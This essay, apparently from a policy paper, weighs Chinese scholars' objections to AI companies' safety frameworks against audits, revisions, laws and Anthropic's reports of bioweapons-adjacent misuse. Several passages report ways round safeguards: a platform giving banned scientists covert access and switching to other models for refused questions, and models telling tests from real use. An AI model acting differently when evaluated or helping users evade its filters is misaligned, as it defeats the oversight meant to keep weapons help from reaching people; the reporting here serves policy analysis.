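Xue Lan, the third scholar in the *People's Daily* interview, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue says that global AI governance can't be left to a few technologically powerful countries, and that countries of every size and ability should take part equally in making the rules. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji argue that the UN is the place to do this because it is the most universal, representative and authoritative organization of governments. They trace its authority to the recognition and mandate its members give it. They list private companies among the causes of today's fragmented governance, saying that companies start their own processes to protect and extend their interests.

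The argument might run like this:

1. Rules about weapons of mass destruction affect the security of every country.
2. Nobody should set such rules for a country that has neither authorized them to do so nor had an equal part in writing the rules.
3. The UN has authority from its member states. AI companies have none from them.
4. So AI companies may not set these rules for the world.

Xue's demand for equal participation is close to this argument's central principle, but Xue was speaking about powerful countries. Xue doesn't apply the principle to companies in the interview, though that would be a natural step.

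The argument also conflates two functions of a safety framework. The first is to stop a model from helping to make a weapon. A company needs no mandate to do this, just as a chemical supplier needs none to refuse a suspicious customer. If Anthropic switched off its filters because no government had authorized them, everyone would be less safe without gaining any say in governance.

A framework also sets how much danger is acceptable. When a company decides that the remaining risk is low enough to release a model, people in Jakarta or Lagos bear some of that risk without having agreed to it. A company that exempts vetted laboratories from its filters also chooses which scientists may ask detailed questions about pathogens. A vaccine researcher in a country with no AI developer could reasonably object that they can't appeal that choice. This lack of a mandate is a reason not to leave these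 decisions to companies alone, though it doesn't make their safeguards wrong.

A dispute over military AI shows that a mandate does not guarantee good judgment. Yang (2026) reports in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*, an interview with Jiang Tianjiao, that Anthropic insisted on keeping its Claude models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance systems. The US government then told its agencies to phase out the company's products. Jiang said that current language models were not predictable, stable or safe enough for those uses and called for international "red lines" on military AI. The government had a mandate from its voters and Anthropic did not, but Jiang's view of whether the models were ready was closer to Anthropic's.

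Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji also ask for less than the phrase "main channel" might suggest. In a note, they define it as a structural role of bringing different mechanisms together, aligning their norms and providing public guarantees, with the cooperation of others, and say it doesn't mean exclusive control. On this definition, company frameworks could continue if companies accepted some alignment with norms agreed at the UN. The legitimacy objection would then be about companies' place in the system, not whether they should have their own rules.

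It is also far from clear that a state's rules would be more accountable to people outside that state than a company's. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign users could not vote out the government that gave the order, as Americans in principle could, and they probably had less influence over the department than over Anthropic, which at least wanted their business.

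Xue's principle that a few technologically powerful countries shouldn't decide for everyone applies to China as much as to the United States. If a Chinese regulator approved a model that anyone could download, people abroad would live with the consequences but would have no vote, court or regulator through which to challenge the decision.

An international agreement would be more legitimate, because other governments would help write it. But individuals would have a voice only through their governments, and some governments listen to their people much more than others. So the legitimacy objection supports agreements between states, but gives little support to replacing a company's rule with that of its home government.

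### The universality objection

Chinese scholars object that company-led safety frameworks cover too few developers and, separately, that most countries have no say in them.

Xue argues that countries can't handle AI safety separately, each "sweeping snow from their own doorstep", as the translation puts it, because a technical flaw in one country might set off a chain reaction around the world. Xue wants countries to develop safety technology together, write unified standards and set up ways to coordinate in an emergency. Yao warns that companies may train and run their models wherever the rules are loosest, which could start a race to the bottom. If Yao is right, strict safeguards at a handful of companies leave a gap that both developers and would-be attackers can use.

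But the limited coverage of company frameworks is an argument for extending their safeguards. If a filter on weapons advice is useful at Anthropic, a developer without one has a reason to adopt it. Limited coverage counts against the frameworks only if they are treated as a complete system, and even Anthropic doesn't claim that its policy is one.

Xiao Qian, the vice dean of Xue's institute, argues for giving countries a voice. Xiao (2026), *China's vision for global AI governance*, an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, takes up a message from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the divide between countries is increasingly about who can shape the technology's future, and less about who has access to it. Tang wants developing countries to have a fair share of seats wherever the rules are written, so that their demands influence AI's direction. Yao fears that without cooperation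 these countries will go on supplying data, buying products and adopting rules that others have made.

Copying Anthropic's thresholds into the law of a hundred countries would greatly widen coverage, but those countries would have no say in setting them and would become the rule adopters that Yao describes. Negotiating new thresholds with all of them would give them a say but leave gaps in coverage during the talks. Anyone who makes the universality objection has to decide which matters more when the two conflict, and none of these scholars addresses that choice. For weapons that could kill on a huge scale, there is a good case for putting coverage first and giving countries that join later a right to reopen the terms.

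A forum in which every country had a proper say might also spend little time on weapons issues such as capability thresholds for pathogens. Xiao says that for many countries of the Global South, uses of AI in health, farming and education are often more immediate than debates about governing the most advanced models. Song says that some countries with less developed AI have little enthusiasm for building a global system because they haven't yet felt the technology's effects. Neither point is a reason to exclude these countries, since a country without an AI industry can still suffer an epidemic.

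Weapons made with AI's help aren't prominent in the scholars' own priorities either. Yao wants countries to define "unacceptable risks" together. The examples don't include biological or chemical weapons, but rather failures of highly autonomous systems, misjudgments by autonomous weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure such as power grids, satellites and banks.

Open models make universal safeguards even harder. Zhou praises three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, for publishing the weights of their leading models, which lets companies, universities and laboratories run them on their own servers. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji also see open models as a way to help developing countries, which seems right as far as access to the technology is concerned.

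Zhou also discusses Evo, a family of specialized AI biology models that scientists have used to design the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs infected *E. coli* and inhibited its growth. Zhou sees possible medical uses but says that malicious use of similar technology could bring risks that are hard to foresee. Evo is not a chatbot, and these viruses don't infect people, but the worry applies to any capable open model, since a downloaded copy runs without the company's filters. Spreading access as widely as possible and guarding every copy are both universal aims, but they conflict, whether a company or the UN writes the rules.

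### A proposal to make the frameworks compulsory in China

Zhang and colleagues start from China's emergency management system rather than from American companies. They note that a national emergency plan released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: prevention, monitoring, rescue and rebuilding.

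Safety frameworks fit the first two phases. Publishing a framework in advance would count as prevention, and running its tests at set intervals as monitoring. The paper compares this to building with fire-resistant materials instead of relying on the fire escape.

These scholars argue that China already has much of the regulatory system it needs but uses it for other risks. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment before release. A 2025 national standard covers 31 categories of risk. But these rules mostly concern content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights and the reliability of the service. Earlier non-binding guidance from the standards committee TC260 had already listed the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among AI's risks. The scholars therefore want regulators to require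 evaluations for catastrophic risks and to oblige the most advanced developers to maintain safety frameworks.

China could also use a domestic version of the method. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line concerns making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

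The proposal would partly meet the accountability objection, since a company couldn't drop its framework whenever it became inconvenient. It would also give the framework a state mandate, though only in the company's home country. The paper cites a similar approach in California, where every large developer of frontier models must publish a framework and follow it.

Under the proposal, as in California, a regulator may end up enforcing very weak promises if the law requires a developer to have a framework but lets the developer choose the thresholds. The compulsory evaluations could help if regulators set the tests or at least saw the results. The rules would still come from one country and cover only developers within its reach. The proposal does show that a Chinese researcher can think companies shouldn't govern themselves and still want to keep nearly everything in the frameworks they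 wrote.

The paper was written in English for an international conference, so it may be weak evidence of opinion inside Chinese ministries. But the idea isn't eccentric. The paper cites a 2024 statement, signed by Xue Lan and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang, that urged governments to build institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". Xue evidently sees no conflict between building such institutions and supporting the UN.

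### Doubts about rules made at the UN

All three scholars in the *People's Daily* interview support a system centered on the UN. This is weak evidence of their private views, because the paper probably would not have printed an attack on government policy. Their reservations are more informative. Xue says that technical breakthroughs usually come before the rules, so governance is always behind the technology. He also complains of too many overlapping mechanisms, including the UN's own, and of a "maze of rules" that is expensive to follow and achieves much less than it should. The newsletter *Tracking People's Daily* describes "deep scepticism" in the interview about whether principles can be turned into results, though the scholars' own words are milder.

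Jiang Xiaojuan argues more bluntly that principles and frameworks for AI ethics have had little effect. Various institutions published at least 200 sets of them between 2016 and mid-2022, and most agree with one another. The EU took three years and four months to turn its draft AI Act into law, and ChatGPT's release during that time upset the draft's assumptions. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and OpenAI's chief executive both backed an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but two years later Jiang saw no practical progress.

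Jiang thinks the problem has deeper causes than slow diplomacy. Regulators understand particular uses of AI less well than the people involved, and companies have stronger incentives to develop the technology than officials have to govern it. It is also now easy to see who would lose from a proposed rule, so those groups organize against it. Jiang therefore wants many overlapping communities of companies, engineers and users, each with its own rules, and a smaller set of firm limits from governments.

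Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji want to strengthen the UN, but they concede that its tools for AI are mostly guidelines and voluntary commitments, and that it is often unclear whether anyone carries them out. They also concede that UN members avoid going deeply into sensitive subjects because the organization works by consensus, and that its new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI are limited to non-military matters. They accept that starting with civilian AI makes agreement easier, but warn that stopping there could leave the world with a minimal consensus that hinders anything more effective.

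Yao, at the same university, reaches a similar conclusion. Yao thinks a single set of high global standards is unlikely in the near term, and so recommends looking for a few prohibitions that all countries can accept, such as bans on cyberattacks and the misuse of models. Yao still wants the UN to be the primary channel but says that its institutions must find a place for technology companies. An earlier Tsinghua study, *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), found that no single proposal for governing AI in international security could dominate in the short term, whether it borrowed from arms control, banned lethal autonomous weapons or set norms for how the technology develops.

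These scholars mostly agree that international rules lag behind the technology, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Jiang Xiaojuan would rely more on companies and the people who use their products, while Zhang and colleagues would write the companies' methods into Chinese law. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji would improve the UN's own mechanisms. They say the UN has no clear policy on how to use the Biological Weapons Convention to keep AI out of the development of biological weapons, but they don't propose one.

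## What company frameworks promise and whom they bind

Jiang Xiaojuan's point that voluntary governance has no power to punish is hard to test from outside a company. Outsiders can more easily check whether companies promise anything definite, because their frameworks are public. They can also fairly easily count the companies that have no framework.

### An audit of twelve frameworks

The most detailed audit so far is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They read the frameworks of twelve companies but left out research papers and the reports that accompany new models, because they wanted to know what each company had formally committed to.

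Two researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention it, 50% if the framework described a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

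| Company | Overall | Governance | Safeguards | Analysis and thresholds | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
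| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median was 18%, partly because the standard is demanding. Airlines and nuclear operators took decades to develop the practices it draws on, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. But they also calculated that a typical company could triple its score, to 54%, by copying the best passage that any of the twelve had written on each criterion.

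Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. The twelve scored much lower on letting anyone else check that decision. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether it had followed its own procedures, not whether the results were safe.

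SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third, which is a possible conflict of interest. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 marks.

### Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

The audit does not grade biology and chemistry separately, because each criterion covers all the dangers in a framework together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest for describing their thresholds in words, at only 50%, and Google DeepMind scored 25%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on a threshold. Companies often refer to "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

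The risk is hard to quantify because nobody can run an experiment in which amateurs use a model to build real weapons, but some companies have been more specific than others. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets out five steps by which someone might make a biological or chemical weapon with a model's help, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best such account in any of the frameworks. Its threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons because it says research into those risks isn't mature enough.

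The companies also measure their models against different baselines. Suppose a new model gives a biology student a lot of help, but a rival's public model already gives just as much. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so the new model might well cross its threshold. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the same model would probably stay below it. Google DeepMind also compares its models with widely available ones. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a fixed threshold. But it allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already reached the same level without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

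Two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions, each in line with its own framework. Relative standards could also let one careless developer lower the bar for several others. The companies answer that a fixed standard puts a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors proceed anyway, an argument Stelling and colleagues take from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

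Vague thresholds have nevertheless had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China. It records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold.

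### What the documents cannot show

This audit grades companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, so a company that wrote fine promises and ignored them would score better than one with careful staff and a short, cautious document. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The audit also gives credit for setting a threshold without checking whether it is in the right place, so a company whose threshold was too high to catch dangerous models in time would get the same mark.

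Even a well-placed threshold depends on tests that can show when a model has crossed it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looked at more than company documents for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, including test results, incidents and survey answers, and seven experts graded them. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The panel included Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, so the judgments are not purely Western. But the index relied largely on what companies chose to disclose, and the Future of Life Institute says it could not verify their claims independently.

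This uncertainty matters more to the accountability objection than the low marks do. Both exercises show that an outsider often couldn't tell whether a company had broken its promises about weapons, either because the promise is too vague to break or because the evidence is inside the company. Neither shows that companies generally break these promises. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies' own use than as a way to hold companies to account.

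### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final one in August. In between, it dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards and removed specific capability thresholds. In February it had promised to notify law enforcement immediately; in August it wrote that it "may" do so. Grok 4, which came out in July, had scored above the draft's thresholds for cyber attack. That doesn't prove that xAI removed them for this reason, but a company that marks its own work will always face the suspicion.

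Google DeepMind's framework also became less definite between version 2.0, in February 2025, and version 3.0, in September. The company had tied its weapons threshold to scientific protocols with both peaceful and hostile uses and to self-replicating agents, but replaced this with a reference to "uplift in reference scenarios". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to weigh a model's added risk against what competitors' models already do. But it extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers. Stelling and colleagues say the company gave no clear reasons for loosening these passages, but note that companies sometimes simplify a public text while improving what they do in private.

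OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no equivalent of an earlier commitment to a team that would look for new kinds of danger. A committee of OpenAI's board can review management's safety decisions, and the board can reverse them, which is more oversight than most companies offer. But the company's leadership can act without waiting for the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute wants that power removed.

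The biggest single change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. It published its reasons at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. Zhang and colleagues report that an official at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and had worked with Anthropic on the original policy, feared a "frog-boiling effect". Without a clear line, risk might rise so gradually that nobody found the moment to stop. METR's *Published company policies* lists two further versions in April and more in May and later, so more than half of Anthropic's nine versions date from 2026. Such revisions let a company correct mistakes much faster than treaty members could, but a foreign government that relied on a particular promise might find it gone within weeks.

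By mid-2026, four leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some made pausing, the strictest commitment in their frameworks, depend on what competitors did. Several also published longer and more detailed frameworks in the same period, as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

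### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) described the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also set out his proposals for legislation. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted better alignment, meaning a model that more reliably does what its developers intend, and better security for the model's weights. Security bears directly on weapons, because filters don't protect a stolen copy.

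Amodei said that no incident lay behind the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it saw the need, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). So the company set the standard, found that it fell short of it, chose how long to wait and will judge when it is ready to restart. The passage announcing the delay doesn't name a test that outsiders could use in January to tell whether Anthropic had met its standard.

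One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the weeks of the pause on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. That may be right, but it gives another country little reason to trust that a pause is real.

The delay probably hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

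OpenAI has also paused training on its own authority, though after an accident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

These cases are evidence that a company will sometimes give up speed for safety without being forced to, but they are little help to a government that needs to know in advance whether a company will stop. Public calls for a wider pause have the same weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support one, but the Future of Life Institute notes that it would depend on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that each could check. Nobody has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

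American critics raise much the same objections as Chinese ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and that limit how fast companies may go, rather than leaving companies to decide alone. AI Safety in China reports that the Chinese legal scholar Zhou Hui has proposed letting the State Council suspend development of a dangerous system under strict criteria. Amodei and Zhou would each give their own state a part in the decision.

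### Laws and outside assessors

Defenders can fairly reply that the frameworks are no longer voluntary. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Developers must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

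The EU is more demanding about what a framework contains. A company that signs the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a framework that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack. The framework must sort risks into tiers by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier beyond anything current models can do. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying duties in the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

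California leaves such details to the company. A prosecutor would have trouble showing that Google DeepMind had ignored "uplift in reference scenarios", and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. They also found that the separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" Anthropic published in December 2025 was less comprehensive than its main policy. If the law applies to that framework rather than the main policy, Anthropic's fuller promises may have no legal force. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company worth about $1 trillion.

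The federal government has relied on promises so far. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) dates from September 29, 2026. Companies that signed it pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic has already gone further than the accord requires. In October it gave a METR team roughly the access its own risk staff have. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, six researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. All twelve companies had scored zero on this point in the audit. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio,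 a biosecurity group, an arrangement more relevant to weapons than most of the others.

OpenAI also works with a variety of outside testers, which is partly why the Future of Life Institute ranks it first of the nine companies on risk assessment.

METR helped create Anthropic's first policy, which might make it a sympathetic judge, although a METR official's criticism of the February revision suggests otherwise. A more serious limit is that Anthropic chose its assessors and agreed the terms with them. METR has access by invitation, without the right of entry that a treaty gives an inspector. Amodei's call for a law on embedded evaluators suggests that he doesn't think invitations are enough.

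### Answering to other countries

Most of these arrangements make companies answerable in their home countries or to assessors they chose. In the version of its policy that SaferAI audited, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections. G42 promises more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates. A health ministry in Kenya would still learn about a dangerous model from the public summary.

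The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Office can demand a framework from an American company because the company wants to sell in Europe. A foreign government can therefore hold a developer to account without a treaty or the UN if it has a market the company doesn't want to lose, but few do. A small state could copy the EU's rules, but a company might find it cheaper to leave than to comply. China has a huge market, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially offers its models there, so Beijing has little leverage of this kind over them.

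Washington has much more direct power. It ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, and the Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. No other government has comparable power. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline would let the American government tell Beijing about an accident, but it would not give Beijing the right to question the company or inspect its model.

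Public reports by METR and others give foreign governments better evidence than they had a year ago. A government can use them to warn its own laboratories or put pressure on Washington. But it cannot order a further test, appeal against a decision to release a model or penalize the developer. The Chinese critics are largely right about this part of the accountability objection, and audits by American nonprofits don't resolve it.

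The same holds for foreign governments worried about a Chinese developer. According to AI Safety in China, the November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference observed that only a few countries take part in cross-border safety evaluations.

### Who has a framework

Twelve companies, none of them Chinese, had published a safety framework by December 2025. Nine are American, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google. The others are G42, Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea.

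All twelve had signed the commitments from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to assess their models, set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and publish a framework. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies have signed, and Zhang and colleagues count eight that have not published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published nothing: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM and Samsung have published something narrower.

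Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, signed at a summit outside the UN and so accepted that a developer should set and publish its own thresholds. Two years later it still had no framework. It was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, and the institute credits it with some useful systems for handling incidents. The reviewers were much harsher about its long-term strategy, which they said left everything to government guidance and amounted to "complete passivity".

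That criticism assumes that a company ought to have its own safety policy. In China's system, the state writes the rules and companies carry them out, so a responsible company follows government guidance. But the existing rules contain little about weapons, so companies may wait a long time for guidance.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. An updated text in July 2025 added a commitment to assess misuse "in frontier fields", which may refer to weapons, and five more companies signed it. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the commitments resemble the early steps of a safety framework, but don't oblige a company to set a capability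 threshold or say in advance what it would do if a model crossed one.

It is hard to tell how well the companies have kept these promises. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber attack without releasing the results. Little of the outside testing concerns weapons. In November 2025, a state think tank published safety ratings for 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and judged two high risk. AI Safety in China expressed surprise that the accompanying report contained nothing about biological, chemical or nuclear dangers.

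The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 comes closest to the American model. Besides its yellow and red lines, it recommends predicting a model's abilities before training, testing them before release and monitoring the model afterwards. For biology it names tests, including two sets of questions that American researchers developed. A Chinese company could adopt the framework without much new work. But a nonprofit laboratory and a consultancy wrote it as an example for others, so it doesn't commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published frameworks.

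### How much of the gap is Chinese

Three of the six signatories with no framework are Chinese, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Companies elsewhere also fall short, and Mistral has the lowest grade in the index, but Chinese developers account for most of the gap when companies are weighted by the capability of their models. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He has an interest in the question, since he runs a competitor and wants to keep export controls on China. If his estimate is roughly right, when an American company releases a model behind special filters, a Chinese developer could have an equivalent within a year without ever having said how it would handle such a model. Several Chinese developers also let anyone download their leading models, which makes the decision before release matter more.

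The complaint that company frameworks cover too few developers is therefore true, but it is awkward for Beijing to make, because Chinese companies could publish frameworks without anyone's permission, and Chinese regulators could require them to do so without a UN vote or American consent. The Chinese commitments show that the country's companies will sign a common text when a state-backed body asks them to.

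Getting more companies to publish frameworks would have limited benefits. xAI has a framework, but the Future of Life Institute graded it below Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none, though it adds that the two Chinese companies' grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. If every large Chinese developer published a framework of median quality, coverage would look nearly complete, but the thresholds would still be vague and the companies' decisions would still be unchecked.

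The other half of the universality objection is that company frameworks give no say to countries without their own AI developers, and new Chinese frameworks would not change that.

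## How company safeguards have worked in practice

The companies' own records of misuse are the most direct evidence of whether their safeguards stop anyone, which a published framework can't show. The most important of these is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026. It covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, and is Anthropic's first report to document misuse that could support biological weapons work.

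### Six reported cases

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a single case. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, the case involved a user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon.

Anthropic describes five cases, all involving working scientists. In May 2026 one of its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later gave editorial help with write-ups of the same research, and the platform began using other companies' models for questions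 that Claude would refuse.

Over several weeks, another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on two of the weakest. The company estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

A third user had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a whole grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Claude answered because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

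The last two users worked on venoms and toxins, mostly as possible medicines, in state-supported programs. The filters hardly interfered with their work. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and both users were experts working on new compounds.

Anthropic's filters mostly worked in the area they were built for but let through a good deal of worrying research outside it. The bans worked less well, at least against an operator determined to return. Anthropic found these cases itself and chose to publish them, so they can't show how much it missed or how often its filters block legitimate work.

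Anthropic's five users also fit the company's thresholds rather poorly. The lower threshold concerns someone with a basic science degree, which may describe Google's user, but Anthropic's users had professional training and several had state backing. If any of them was working on a weapon, which Anthropic doesn't allege, the state's role would fall under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

### How Anthropic judged intent

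None of the five openly asked for a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic argues that people who openly state a harmful aim are usually amateurs, because a skilled person can present the same request as ordinary science. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

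Anthropic therefore looked at the circumstances as well as the questions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative divides its criteria into technical and social ones. The technical criteria include whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic and how capable the model was. The social criteria include the user's country of origin, the institution's credibility, the maturity of the research and any attempt to hide an identity or location.

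The phrase "country of origin" comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Anthropic doesn't name the countries in its biological cases, referring instead to regions where it doesn't offer Claude, but it still considered location. In one of the toxin cases, it cited international compliance assessments that raise concerns about the place where the researcher worked. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

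Some of these signs are weak. Anyone in an unsupported region has to hide their location to use Claude at all, so hiding it is little evidence of why they want the model. State funding is common in biology, so it is suspicious only to someone who already distrusts the state.

An institution's standing can count for or against a user. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and the data suggested that the group probably had the virus itself. That made the research more believable as science than work by an amateur without a laboratory, but also more dangerous if the purpose was bad.

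Other signs are harder to explain innocently. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in progress reports for a national program. This might have been ordinary secrecy about unpublished work, but a reviewer would want to know more. Klein said Anthropic also doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the military institute's research into a weapon, but finds it concerning that a military institution would do such research.

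Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it didn't have to determine their intent first. A scientist doing the same work in a supported location, such as Boston, might have kept their account.

### A private company's view of foreign laboratories

Anthropic says that AI providers now see threats that governments and intergovernmental organizations can't, and these cases support that claim. The company read draft grant applications and internal progress reports, in one case while the research was still at a very early stage. The BWC has no inspectors who could have looked for such documents. In the chapter on conventional weapons, which describes cases in China, Russia and Yemen, Anthropic notes that governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to uncover such programs by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources. Those methods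 usually uncover a program only after the weapon has been built.

But Anthropic, a private American company, was also judging foreign scientists by its own criteria, based on conversations they thought were private. It has good reason to withhold their names and institutions, because exposure could harm them, but this also prevents anyone outside the company from checking whether it was right.

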